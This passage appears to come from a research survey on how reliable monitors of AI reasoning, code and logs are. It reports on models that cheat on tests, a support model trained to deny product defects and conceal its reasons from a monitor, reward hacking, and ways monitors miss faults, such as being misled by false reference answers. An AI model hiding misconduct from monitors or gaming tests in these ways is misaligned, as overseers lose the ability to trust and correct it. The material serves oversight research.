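Xu could calculate TV because the experiment fixed how often every trace occurred. Nobody can do that for a model's ordinary reasoning, so researchers use indirect measures. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, define two, each scored from 0 to 4:

- Legibility is whether the user who wrote the prompt could follow the reasoning unaided. The reasoning may be wrong or confused and still earn full marks.
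- Coverage is whether the trace contains all the reasoning that user would need to reach the model's answer, without adding any important steps.

A language model assigns the scores using written instructions that include examples. In one, a user asks in English for the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4, and a model correctly answers 5.

| Trace | Legibility | Coverage |
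|---|---|---|
| Names Pythagoras' theorem and works through the arithmetic | 4 | 4 |
| Gives the arithmetic without naming the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| Says only that it must take the square root of 25 | 4 | 2 |
| Gives the theorem and the full reasoning in German | 0 | 4 |
| Random letters | 0 | 0 |

Emmons and colleagues checked the scoring in two ways. First, they wrote damaged versions of a good solution to a chemistry problem and confirmed that each received the score they expected. This is weak evidence, because they had revised the instructions until the scores matched. Second, they automatically damaged a larger set of real traces. Encoding the text, replacing words with nonsense or changing language every few words cut average legibility from nearly 100% of the maximum to 50% or less. Removing paragraphs or an important step lowered coverage but often left legibility high, so the two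 scores can detect different kinds of damage.

They then scored the traces of five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on difficult science, mathematics and puzzle questions. The models' average legibility ranged from 97.3% to 99.9%, and their average coverage from 95.3% to 99.4%. Where coverage fell short, some traces omitted most of the calculation, and others did not show that a crucial step was a guess.

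These results come from favourable conditions. Emmons and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly and that were hard enough to require written reasoning, and no model was trying to hide anything. The scores are also not error rates, because a trace can contain every step needed to reach the answer while omitting the one fact a monitor is looking for, such as a hint that influenced the model. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a verifier can reach an unambiguous answer from the reasoning. This measure is similar to coverage and has the same limitation.

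### Traces in another language

The German trace about the triangle gets the same legibility score as random letters, although a German speaker could check every step. Emmons and colleagues chose this rule because they think a monitor should flag an unexpected change of language as an anomaly. They accept that the rule may be too strict for translation tasks, or for models that reason mainly in one language regardless of the user's language. DeepSeek-R1, for example, occasionally switched to Chinese.

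The rule suits a human reader who knows only the language of the prompt, but a German trace is not opaque to an AI monitor that reads German well. A translation that keeps every detail also leaves TV unchanged, because a reader could translate the trace back and recover everything that distinguished sound runs from faulty ones. In Xu's terms, reasoning in German can increase the knowledge shortfall of a monitor with poor German, but not the irreducible shortfall.

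An operator who flagged every trace with a legibility score of 0 would therefore create false positives. If 5% of sound traces were in a different language from the prompt, this rule alone would flag all of that 5%, even if the monitor could interpret them perfectly.

A high legibility score can also mislead. The German trace would receive full marks if the user had asked in German, but a monitor with weak German would read it no better. This matters for models like those in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which researchers trained to reason in Greek. To check that the models kept to Greek, the researchers labelled the language of every sentence in about 150 traces per condition. An overall percentage can miss a short passage in another language, and a monitor could also miss a fault if the only incriminating sentence were in such a passage.

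Legibility scores cannot replace a direct test of the monitor. For that test, researchers would give the monitor the same sound and faulty traces in both languages and compare its error rates between them. Bilingual readers would check the traces.

### Minified and decompiled code

Code can also become harder to read without changing what it does. A minifier shortens a program by deleting comments and spaces and replacing long names with short ones. A decompiler reconstructs source code from a compiled program, which usually lacks the comments and many of the original names.

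Both processes make some evidence harder to read and remove other evidence entirely. A monitor can still follow values through a minified program to see whether it writes past the end of an array, but it cannot tell that a function renamed `f` was supposed to recognise administrators. Misses should therefore rise most for faults that depend on the programmer's intent, unless the monitor also receives a specification.

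Opacity's effect on false positives is harder to predict. A monitor might treat unreadable code as suspicious because attackers disguise their code, or it might pass the code because it finds nothing definite. In Moon and colleagues' experiment, even harmless additions such as comments and unused functions moved Gemini's verdicts in opposite directions.

An operator could separate the causes by testing the same sound and faulty programs in three forms: original, minified, and minified with a list of the original names. If the list restores the original error rates, the missing names caused the change. If it does not, the cause is the altered layout or the loss of evidence in the comments.

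### Influences missing from necessary reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's written reasoning can omit an important influence even when the model cannot solve the problem without writing it out. Some researchers had hoped that difficult tasks would prevent such omissions, because reasoning the model needs to reach an answer cannot be a story invented to justify an answer it already had.

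One of their tasks was to diagnose thyroid conditions from patient records. They deleted one detail, such as the patient's sex, and measured how much less often the model gave the correct diagnosis. If p₁ is the share of correct answers with the detail and p₀ the share without it, then the detail influenced at least this fraction of the correct answers:

(p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁

For example, if a model is right 50% of the time with the detail and 40% without it, the detail influenced at least a fifth of its correct answers. This assumes that, when the detail is present, the model reaches the correct answer without using it no more than 40% of the time. A second language model then judged whether each trace used the detail in its reasoning. If the share that did was below the calculated minimum, some traces had left out the detail's influence. People checked 498 of the judge's labels and agreed with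 at least 93% of them on each dataset.

Bürger and colleagues looked for omissions at increasing levels of necessity.

| Level | What the reasoning is needed for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | Omissions found, as in earlier studies |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | Omissions found |
| 2 | Processing the influence itself | Omissions found for two details in the thyroid task |
| 3 | Processing the influence over many consecutive steps | Not tested |

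A case counted as level 1 if the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without reasoning. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct thyroid diagnoses at this level, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The model's reasoning traces almost never used either. They also left out the influence of age and sex on its answers in a second medical task.

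An influence could still bypass the written reasoning by acting only when the model turns that reasoning into an answer. To test this, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning written without the detail in the prompt and cut it off where the model had settled on an answer. They then added the detail to the prompt without changing the reasoning. This produced only 7% of the detail's total effect on the answer for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence had therefore acted through the written reasoning, even though the reasoning did not mention it.

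An influence can leave evidence in the traces even if no trace mentions it. For example, the patient's sex might change which symptoms a trace discusses, which would put TV above zero. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues found that simple word-frequency statistics often beat language-model monitors across nine tasks that involve analysing reasoning traces. Evidently, some traces contain useful evidence that a monitor reading for meaning does not use.

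Bürger and colleagues detect an influence as Xu's second run does, by changing the input and comparing the results. This takes many runs because the model's answers vary by chance. Even with batches of 1,000 traces for each condition, they could tell only how often a detail had an influence, not which answers it had affected. Xu proves that the number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the effect's size, so an influence half as large takes about four times as many runs to detect.

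Bürger and colleagues studied harmless influences in four models with at most 31 billion parameters, so larger models may state more of what affects them. They expect monitoring to work at level 3 if the influence takes enough consecutive steps to process. Planning to sabotage a program might take that many steps, while a slight bias towards one diagnosis might not. This would fit the results of *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, in which monitors detected far fewer influences when the prompt nudged the model without telling it to hide anything.

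Researchers disagree about how much such omissions matter. Zaman and Srivastava's *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace is bound to leave things out when it turns a model's computation into linear text, and that an incomplete trace need not be unfaithful. That is a fair defence of the trace as an explanation, but a monitor looking for the omitted influence will still miss it. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, examines whether traces contain enough for developers to monitor models, and its experiments suggest that they might. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) likewise reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

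### Training models to write more informative traces

Anwar and colleagues tried to put more evidence into the trace. They had a model write several traces and outputs for the same prompt, and rewarded each trace for how well it predicted the output that followed it:

reward = [log p(output given its own trace) − log(average p(output given each sampled trace))] ÷ output length

The reward is high when a trace points clearly to one output and near zero when the trace could equally well have preceded any of the outputs. Training concentrated on the least informative traces. It also penalised the model for changing which outputs follow a given trace, to discourage it from improving its score by developing a private code. Training did not use a monitor, so the model did not learn to satisfy or evade a particular one.

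One experiment started with a small model trained to cheat on programming tasks. It wrote programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and its traces concealed this. A monitor then read the traces and flagged suspected cheating. The first row of the table describes the starting model, and the other rows show the results after different kinds of further training.

| Training | Average trace length (tokens) | Cheating detected | False positives | Balanced accuracy |
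|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 53 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 49% |
| Reward for informative traces, with the penalty | 237 | 37.4% | 3.9% | 67% |
| Reward for longer traces only | 233 | 3.9% | 3.0% | 50% |
| Reward for informative traces, without the penalty | 359 | 54.5% | 20.1% | 67% |

Trace length explains little of the improvement, because traces of nearly the same average length gave detection rates of 37.4% and 3.9%. Leaving out the penalty raised detection further but produced five times as many false positives. Balanced accuracy does not reflect the practical difference between including the penalty and leaving it out. If 5% of programs cheated, about a third of the monitor's flags would be correct with the penalty, and about an eighth without it.

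In the first two rows, the monitor's balanced accuracy is 49% on the starting model's traces and 67% on the retrained model's. Under Xu's limit, 67% is possible only if TV is at least about 0.33, so the retrained model's traces must contain evidence that separates cheating from honest work. The 49% does not show that the starting model's traces lacked such evidence, since the monitor may have failed to use it.

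The training also changed how the model behaved, which complicates the comparison. The share of programs that cheated fell from 86% to 27%, so the second detection rate comes from a different and smaller set of faults. Some of the remaining cheating may have been easier to spot for reasons unrelated to the traces.

A second experiment found a larger gain. Anwar and colleagues used a customer-support model that, after training on documents describing a monitor, had learned to deny product defects and hide its reasons. Further training raised a monitor's detection rate for these denials from 39.5% to 93.1%, with almost no change in trace length. The share of relevant conversations in which the model denied defects also fell, from 55.6% to 24.5%.

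Training can also remove evidence. When Anwar and colleagues rewarded GPT-OSS-120B for shorter reasoning, its average combined score for legibility and coverage on a set of hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Training for informative traces recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length, so much of the lost evidence took little space to restore.

### Summaries of reasoning

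A monitor run by an outside company may never receive the full trace. OpenAI gives users of its reasoning models a summary instead. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a setting in Anthropic's interface that returns the raw reasoning, but *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's users receive only a short summary. For the Claude models examined in the second paper, the full reasoning was about five times as long as the summary. The same paper reports that a cheaper, less capable model typically writes these summaries.

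A summary might leave out only repetition, so the difference in length does not show how much evidence is missing. But a summary written from the trace alone cannot contain more evidence about a fault than the trace does. Anyone with the full trace could write the same summary and apply the same monitor to it, so the best monitor of full traces is at least as accurate as the best monitor of summaries. In Xu's terms, summarising can lower TV but cannot raise it.

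A particular monitor might still do better with the summary. Two of the models in Xu's test of longer sessions failed when irrelevant text surrounded the evidence, and a good summary would remove that text. Whether the summary helps more than it hurts depends on what the summariser leaves out, and an operator without the full traces cannot check that.

Sometimes a monitor has almost nothing to read. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of how models reason about European Court of Human Rights cases, found that OpenAI's summaries were often empty, so it assessed only the final answers. A monitor that received an empty summary would also have only the answer to go on, and its error rates on full traces would no longer apply.

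Models that reason in numerical states instead of words leave no readable trace, so a monitor needs access to their internal activity or a tool that translates that activity into text. According to *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026), how well monitoring works depends more on this access and on the structure of the task than on whether the model reasons in words.

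## Reasoning errors behind a correct answer

A reasoning trace can get full marks for legibility and coverage and still contain a false step. Whether a monitor flags that step can depend on whether the final answer is right.

### Visible and hidden faults

A fault is visible if it makes the artifact's result wrong, and hidden if the result is right and only the steps leading to it are wrong. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of a hidden fault. A solver simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both 6s, which leaves 1/4. The answer is correct, but the same method would turn 26/64 into 2/4 instead of 13/32.

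A monitor that knows the right answer, or can work it out, can detect faulty reasoning without reading the steps if the final answer is wrong. If the final answer is correct, the monitor can detect the fault only by checking the steps.

Mang and colleagues classified 131 hidden faults in a small model's mathematics. The most common type, with 34 cases, was ignoring a condition, such as dividing by x without checking that x is not zero. In 21 cases, the solution jumped to a correct expression without a valid derivation. The model may have memorised some of those answers. When it had to answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of these problems, compared with 63% of those with other hidden faults.

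Larger models also reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. On 32 questions that the small model had never answered correctly with sound reasoning, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers had faulty reasoning, as did 12 of o4-mini's 25. These questions were chosen to be difficult, so the rates could be much lower on other questions.

### How physicists and models labelled 237 solutions

Yeadon and colleagues, whose stepwise test appeared earlier, used questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions. They kept physics questions that needed several steps of reasoning and had one exact answer, and dropped those with ambiguous or inconsistent wording. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one solution in numbered steps for each of the remaining 79 questions, with no errors planted.

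Each solution has one label for whether the final answer is correct and another for the first step, if any, that makes a false claim. A false claim counts even if the solution later corrects it or never uses it. Abandoning an approach or leaving out a proof does not count as an error.

Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 labelled all 237 through a structured debate. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing who had proposed which label. On solutions labelled by both, the physicists and the models agreed on whether the answer was correct in 95.6% of cases and on whether the reasoning contained an error in 79.3%. When both named a faulty step, they chose the same one only 51.4% of the time.

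The final labels mark 130 solutions as sound, 83 as having a wrong answer, and 24 as having a correct answer but a false step. The lead author decided the label for 16 of those 24. The correct answers were also available during labelling, which may have made hidden faults easier to overlook. If so, the monitors were right to flag some of the solutions counted as false positives.

### Error rates without the correct answer

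The table gives the eight monitors' error rates when they judged complete solutions without the correct answer, with d' and c calculated from those rates.

| Monitor | False positives | Misses | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 92.2% | 2.8% | 0.5 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 62.0% | 32.4% | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 26.4% | 65.7% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.7% | 35.2% | 0.5 | −0.1 |
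| Grok 4.3 | 16.3% | 57.4% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 10.1% | 61.1% | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.8% | 23.1% | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.9% | 27.4% | 2.4 | 0.6 |

DeepSeek flagged 94.5% of all solutions. It would rank first on misses alone, but it passed only 10 of the 130 sound solutions. Llama separates sound from faulty solutions about as well as DeepSeek, but its error rates are very different because it flags less readily. Grok and Fable have the same criterion, but Fable has about half as many misses and a quarter as many false positives because its discrimination is better.

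The monitors also rated their confidence that each solution contained an error. DeepSeek rated a randomly chosen faulty solution higher than a randomly chosen sound one only 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance, so raising its threshold for flagging errors would not fix its performance.

### What the correct answer adds

Yeadon and colleagues then supplied the benchmark's reference answer to each question, which they had corrected where necessary. Average balanced accuracy rose from 63.7% to 71.2% when they described the answer as unverified, and to 79.6% when they described it as known to be correct. Their instructions included a warning that a correct final answer does not prove the reasoning sound.

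The table compares the average error rates without an answer and with the answer described as correct. The published averages imply the approximate figures.

| | No answer supplied | Correct answer supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Sound solutions flagged | 34.5% | 24.3% |
| Visible faults missed | about 35% | about 5% |
| Hidden faults missed | about 48% | about 56% |

The detection rate rose by 29.9 percentage points for visible faults and fell by 8.3 points for hidden faults. The 95% confidence interval for hidden faults ran from a fall of 19.6 points to a rise of 3.0. With only 24 solutions, the hidden-fault result gives no evidence of improvement but does not establish a decline.

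Giving the monitors the correct answer barely changed their balanced accuracy on solutions that reached it, from 58.6% to 59.7%. They flagged fewer sound solutions, but also fewer with hidden faults. The average rates give a d' (sensitivity) of about 0.5 both with and without the answer, while c (bias toward passing a solution) rises from about 0.2 to 0.4. Knowing that the answer was right made the monitors more willing to pass a solution, with little sign that it helped them judge the steps.

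A simple program that flagged every solution whose answer differed from the reference could outperform the average monitor on this test without reading the reasoning. It would catch all 83 visible faults, miss all 24 hidden ones and raise no false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of 88.8%. Qwen3 32B also looks far stronger on visible faults when it has the answer, catching 96.2% of them, close to Fable's 98.8%.

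The overall miss rate depends heavily on the mix of faults. Hidden faults made up 22% of the faulty solutions, and the monitors with the correct answer missed about 16% of faults overall. If half the faults had been hidden and the miss rate for each kind had stayed the same, they would have missed about 31%.

Having the answer helped the monitors flag faulty solutions more than it helped them find the faulty step. They identified the first false step in 26.1% of faulty solutions when they didn't have the answer and 37.9% when they did. With the answer, they also placed more flags after the first error, which would happen if they worked backwards from a wrong conclusion, though the experiment can't confirm that they did.

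In another test, the monitors gave a verdict, saw the correct answer, and could then revise their verdict. On average, after seeing the answer, they flagged 93.8% of the visible faults they had missed at first, but only 18.0% of the hidden ones.

### Changing only the supplied answer

Solutions with visible and hidden faults may differ in other ways, such as how serious the errors are. To remove these differences, Yeadon and colleagues ran a paired experiment on seven of the monitors, keeping each solution the same and changing only the reference answer. The instructions always described the reference answer as known to be correct.

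Suppose a faulty solution concludes that an energy is 12 joules when the right answer is 15. The true reference given to the monitor lists the answer as 15, while the false reference lists it as 12, matching the solution. For 82 faulty solutions, replacing the true reference with the false one reduced the share flagged by an average of 65.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60.2 to 71.1).

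For 50 sound solutions, the experimenters did the reverse, replacing the correct reference answer with a wrong answer another model gave to the same question. The share of solutions flagged rose by 58.0 points (45.1 to 69.9).

The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Monitor | Faulty solutions flagged: false matching reference instead of the true one | Faulty solutions flagged: false matching reference instead of none | Sound solutions flagged: false conflicting reference instead of the true one |
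|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −19.5 | −18.3 | +20.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | −56.1 | −23.2 | +45.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | −74.4 | −24.4 | +72.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −81.5 | −58.5 | +66.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | −79.3 | −26.8 | +72.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −72.0 | −57.3 | +63.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −78.7 | −64.1 | +65.8 |

The middle column is the most important for judging whether the monitors were checking the reasoning. With a false reference answer, their detection rate for faulty solutions was 38.9 percentage points lower than with no reference, so the false answer did more than cancel the benefit of a true one. Fable's strong discrimination did not protect it, and its detection rate fell from 83.3% to 19.2%.

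The false answer also led monitors to miss errors they had otherwise caught. In 177 cases, a monitor without a reference answer had correctly identified the first false step. The same monitor passed 2 of those solutions when given the true reference answer and 98 when given the false one that matched the solution's conclusion.

The conflicting references led the monitor to invent errors. Of 199 new flags on sound solutions, 165 placed the supposed error in a step before the conclusion. A reviewer who received such a flag could not easily tell that a bad reference had caused it.

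Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) found similar false positives in exam marking. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, five models marked 1,151 answers to school and textbook questions. Their combined marks were off by an average of 12.7% of the available marks with no supplied solution, 8.3% with a true one and 31.6% with a false one. With false solutions, the correlation between the models' ranking of answers and the human ranking fell only modestly, from 0.85 to 0.77. This is weaker evidence of misplaced trust than the paired experiment, because the models were instructed to mark strictly against the supplied solution.

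### Correct answers without a reference

A monitor that can solve a problem itself can compare its own answer with the one it is checking. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested whether this ability makes a monitor overlook flawed reasoning. They planted flaws in the reasoning of solutions to mathematics problems and left the correct answers unchanged. Some solutions lacked an essential step, some had their steps in random order, some used circular reasoning, and some relied on a premise missing from the question.

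Nine models graded solutions that had correct answers but planted flaws in the reasoning. GPT-5 missed 48.4% of the flaws, and Fable, the best of the nine, missed 16.6%. When the answer was also wrong, no model missed more than 2.6%. The models wrongly marked down at most 9.5% of sound solutions, so they were not simply poor at grading.

The 195 people in the study missed 25.5% of flaws behind correct answers and 19.7% of flaws behind wrong ones, a much smaller difference than the models showed. But the people saw only problems from the easier of the two main sources, so the comparison somewhat favors them.

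Sun and colleagues also took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and increased the final answer by one, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The models then reversed between 50.5% and 87.3% of their verdicts. They were right to flag the altered solutions, since the answers were now wrong, but the reasoning had contained the same flaws before the change.

Some of the misses may reflect disagreement about what counts as a flaw. The models did worst on missing steps, and people did little better than chance on them. Yeadon and colleagues would not count an omitted step as an error, although this test's instructions told graders to do so. One of the published examples is also arguable. The problem involves 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the solution invokes an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to reach 20 trucks. GPT 6 Astra gave the solution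 full marks and credited it with an equation it did not contain. But the solution does state in words that 20 and its double add up to 60, which is a valid check of the answer.

Belief in a conclusion can also distort judgements of logic. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), 14 models judged short arguments and were on average 10.8 points more accurate when the logically correct answer matched intuition. The gap was under 2 points for the strongest models, but they scored close to 100% on these arguments, which left little room for bias to appear.

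### When trusting a reference is reasonable

Yeadon and colleagues accept that a monitor may reasonably treat a reliable reference as evidence about the reasoning. In their data, 45% of all 237 solutions were faulty, compared with only 16% of the 154 whose answers matched the corrected reference. A monitor would therefore be right to become less suspicious after seeing a match.

Withdrawing an earlier objection could even be reasonable. Without the reference, the average monitor flagged about 52% of the 24 hidden faults and 34.5% of the 130 sound solutions, so only about a fifth of its flags on solutions with correct answers were right, and it could not distinguish those from the false alarms. This justification is weaker for a monitor like Fable, which rarely flags sound solutions.

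A match with a reference answer is also good evidence that an answer is correct. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges compared 624 answers with references. They accepted only 5 wrong answers but rejected 66 right ones, mostly because the references were incomplete. A mismatch is therefore less reliable evidence than a match.

The reference answer can be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues found faulty reference answers for 16 of the 99 physics questions they examined closely. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 benchmark items and could confirm only 668 without changes. They revised 1,143 and left 689 unresolved, although some revisions concerned the question or the explanation instead of the answer. When a model gives the same wrong answer as the benchmark, it accidentally creates a case in which a false reference matches the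 model's answer.

Monitors do not always defer to a reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that were told to grade factual answers against a reference, then swapped in a false one. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at following the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, because it often relied on what it already knew. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Models may defer more on hard physics because they are less sure of the answer, but GPT-5's result suggests that some newer models follow a false reference even on familiar facts.

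Giving a monitor the reference answer also does not ensure that it checks the argument. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave a jury of three OpenAI models some code, another model's security analysis of it, and the reference answer. The jury labelled only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect and often called the others partially correct. It unanimously accepted one analysis that claimed memory would overflow because the function measuring a piece of text would stop at an early end marker. The functions copying the text stop at the same marker, so the overflow could not happen that way. Stricter instructions that required quoted evidence from the code led the jury to call almost no analysis correct.

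Trusting a good reference answer can lower a monitor's total errors while making it worse at finding hidden faults. If the operator has a reliable reference answer, a program can compare the system's answer with it, and the monitor is useful mainly for the faults that this comparison misses.

### From physics mistakes to misconduct

Yeadon and colleagues see faulty reasoning behind a correct answer as structurally similar to sabotage and to reward hacking, in which a model earns credit without doing the task as intended. Both can produce an acceptable result by unacceptable means. For example, the cheating programs in Anwar and colleagues' experiment passed the visible tests.

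The 24 hidden faults are poor stand-ins for misconduct, however. None was deliberate, and most had no bearing on the answer.

| Role of the error | Solutions | Flagged, no answer supplied | Flagged, correct answer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of an exploratory attempt, or later repaired | 8 | 45% | 36% |
| A side claim that the answer did not need | 7 | 45% | 38% |
| A calculation or algebra error that left the answer unchanged | 7 | 57% | 55% |
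| A failure in the argument for the answer | 2 | 88% | 56% |

In one of the calculation errors, the same wrong factor appeared in two places and cancelled out. In one of the two serious failures, the model had to say whether fitting a mute to a violin's bridge would raise or lower a certain resonance frequency. It correctly answered that the frequency would fall, but its argument was about the amplitude.

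The 56% miss rate for hidden faults overstates how often the monitors passed an argument that failed, because it includes slips that the solution later corrected, which many reviewers would not mind a monitor passing. The two serious cases are too few to give a separate rate. The eight monitors flagged them in 14 of 16 judgements without the answer and in 9 of 16 with it.

It is also unclear whether misconduct would be easier or harder to catch than these errors. A model trying to avoid detection could disguise the faulty step, which no model in this study did. But if a model openly wrote a plan to cheat in its trace, a monitor could recognise it without expertise in physics.

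The paired experiment shows that a trusted sign of a good result can make a monitor pass reasoning it would otherwise flag. This concern is narrower, but the evidence for it is firmer because the experiment used 82 solutions with wrong answers and did not depend on the 24 hidden faults. In software, a note that all tests have passed could have the same effect. In Shahriar and colleagues' experiment, notes about an earlier security scan had a similar effect on Llama. An operator could check for this effect by showing a monitor the same faulty changes with and without the test results.

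## Logs that change in format and normal behaviour

A log anomaly detector compares new activity with past activity because it rarely has a correct answer to check against. Its error rates can therefore change when the system it watches changes, even if nobody has altered the detector.

### From raw lines to an alarm

Suppose a login server writes three lines whenever an employee signs in and later signs out:

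```
09:14:02 login accepted for user amira from 10.0.4.17
09:14:03 session 8841 opened
11:31:40 session 8841 closed
```

The usual pipeline, which *LLM4Log* describes in outline, turns such lines into an alarm in five steps.

1. The detector collects the raw lines.
2. A parser replaces values such as names, numbers and addresses with a placeholder. What remains is a log template, so the second line becomes `session * opened`.
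3. The detector groups the templates into sequences, such as all those from one session or one five-minute window.
4. It scores each sequence. DeepLog, a well-known detector from 2017, learns which templates usually come next in normal sequences, so an unexpected template raises the score.
5. If the score is above the threshold, the operator gets an alarm.

The program's source code contains the exact templates, but operators often don't have the code, so the parser has to infer the templates from the log lines. The table shows how a change in wording or a parsing mistake can affect a detector that learned from the three lines above.

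| Event | First two templates in the sequence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Normal login | `login accepted for user * from *`, `session * opened` | Passed |
| Normal login after developers reword the second message | `login accepted for user * from *`, `session * started` | False positive |
| Normal login by a new employee, when the parser treats names as fixed text | `login accepted for user bruno from *`, `session * opened` | False positive |
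| Session opens after a rejected login | `login rejected for user * from *`, `session * opened` | Flagged correctly |
| The same fault, when the parser merges "accepted" and "rejected" | `login * for user * from *`, `session * opened` | Missed |

A different threshold would not correct these errors. The reworded login can look as unfamiliar as a real fault, so a threshold high enough to pass the login might also pass the fault. After the merger, the fault and a normal login produce identical sequences, so Xu's limit applies and no detector that reads only the templates can distinguish them.

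### Does more accurate parsing help?

In *Impact of Log Parsing on Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection*, Khan, Shin and colleagues (2023) found no strong correlation between parser accuracy and detector accuracy, although the preceding examples suggest that a more accurate parser should make a detector more accurate. They combined 13 parsers with seven detectors and measured parser accuracy in three ways, including the share of messages grouped correctly and the share given exactly the right template. None of these measures' correlations with the detectors' F1 scores reached 0.7, their threshold for a strong correlation.

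DeepLog's F1 depends partly on which messages the parser groups incorrectly. Two parsers grouped 37% and 40% of the HDFS messages correctly, but DeepLog's F1 was 0.73 with one and 0.10 with the other because the parsers made mistakes on different messages.

Accuracy may still matter, since 17 of the 21 correlations on HDFS were positive and the highest was 0.66. Hadoop, the other dataset used for the correlations, adds little evidence because its test set contained only 11 logs, ten of them anomalous, and four of the detectors flagged all 11.

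Khan and colleagues propose judging a parser by whether normal and anomalous sequences remain distinguishable after parsing. To test this, they merged templates until some normal and anomalous sequences became identical. On HDFS, average F1 fell from 0.68 to 0.51 for DeepLog and from 0.64 to 0.23 for PLELog, another detector. It fell by only 0.04 for a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. F1 does not show whether false positives or misses increased.

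A parser could keep normal and anomalous sequences distinguishable by leaving every line unchanged, but a detector also needs templates that repeat often enough to learn from. The parser LogCluster produced 39,998 templates from HDFS logs that had only 26. Nearly all of LogCluster's templates appeared only in normal or only in anomalous sequences, but the detector DeepLog had an F1 of only 0.26 because the templates repeated too little.

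### DeepParse on production logs

*DeepParse* (Shetaia and Kauffman, 2026) uses a language model to improve log parsing without running the model on every line. The model reads 50 sample lines and writes search patterns for the parts that vary. A conventional parser, Drain, then applies those patterns to the full log.

The method was tested on authentication and configuration logs from an industrial partner. The anomaly detector, LogBERT, had the same design throughout, and only the parser that prepared its input changed.

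| Logs | Parser | Parsing accuracy | F1 | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Drain | 0.89 | 0.912 | 147 |
| Authentication | DeepParse | 0.98 | 0.947 | 96 |
| Configuration | Drain | 0.85 | 0.901 | 211 |
| Configuration | DeepParse | 0.97 | 0.939 | 123 |

DeepParse reduced false alarms by 35% on authentication logs and 42% on configuration logs. This is compatible with Khan and colleagues' finding, because DeepParse corrected a kind of mistake that makes normal activity look new. Shetaia and Kauffman inspected 50 false alarms that occurred with Drain and attributed 68% to variable values that the parser had left in the templates. Most of the others involved rare but legitimate events, such as disaster recovery drills, which would still be rare with better parsing.

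If the 68% applied to the authentication logs, perfect parsing would have removed about 100 of the 147 daily false alarms. DeepParse reduced them by 51, so it either failed to fix some parsing mistakes or introduced new false alarms.

The evidence on misses is much thinner. Shetaia and Kauffman report neither the miss rate nor the number of anomalies, but the F1 scores give a clue:

F1 = 2 × faults caught ÷ (2 × faults caught + false alarms + misses)

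If the F1 scores and the daily counts describe the same data, removing 51 false alarms a day could have raised F1 on the authentication logs to only about 0.941, so the reported 0.947 would mean that misses fell too. On the configuration logs, fewer false alarms could explain the whole improvement. Neither result gives a miss rate, and the daily counts cannot be converted into false positive rates without the number of normal sequences.

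Shetaia and Kauffman also labelled the anomalies themselves by comparing each sequence with known incident reports. They say the anomalies, such as repeated login failures, were easy to recognise. But if an incident went unreported and they labelled it normal, a correct alarm about it would count as a false alarm.

### Rewordings, reorderings and real updates

Developers change log messages, and better parsing cannot prevent this. Researchers call such logs unstable. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Log-Based Anomaly Detection on Unstable Log Data*, measured these changes in a Microsoft online service. By version 8 of the software, 30.3% of its log templates had changed since version 1. In logs collected about a month apart, more than 90% of the later sequences were new, and one added message, "Setting OCSSession as *", accounted for 84.2% of the new ones.

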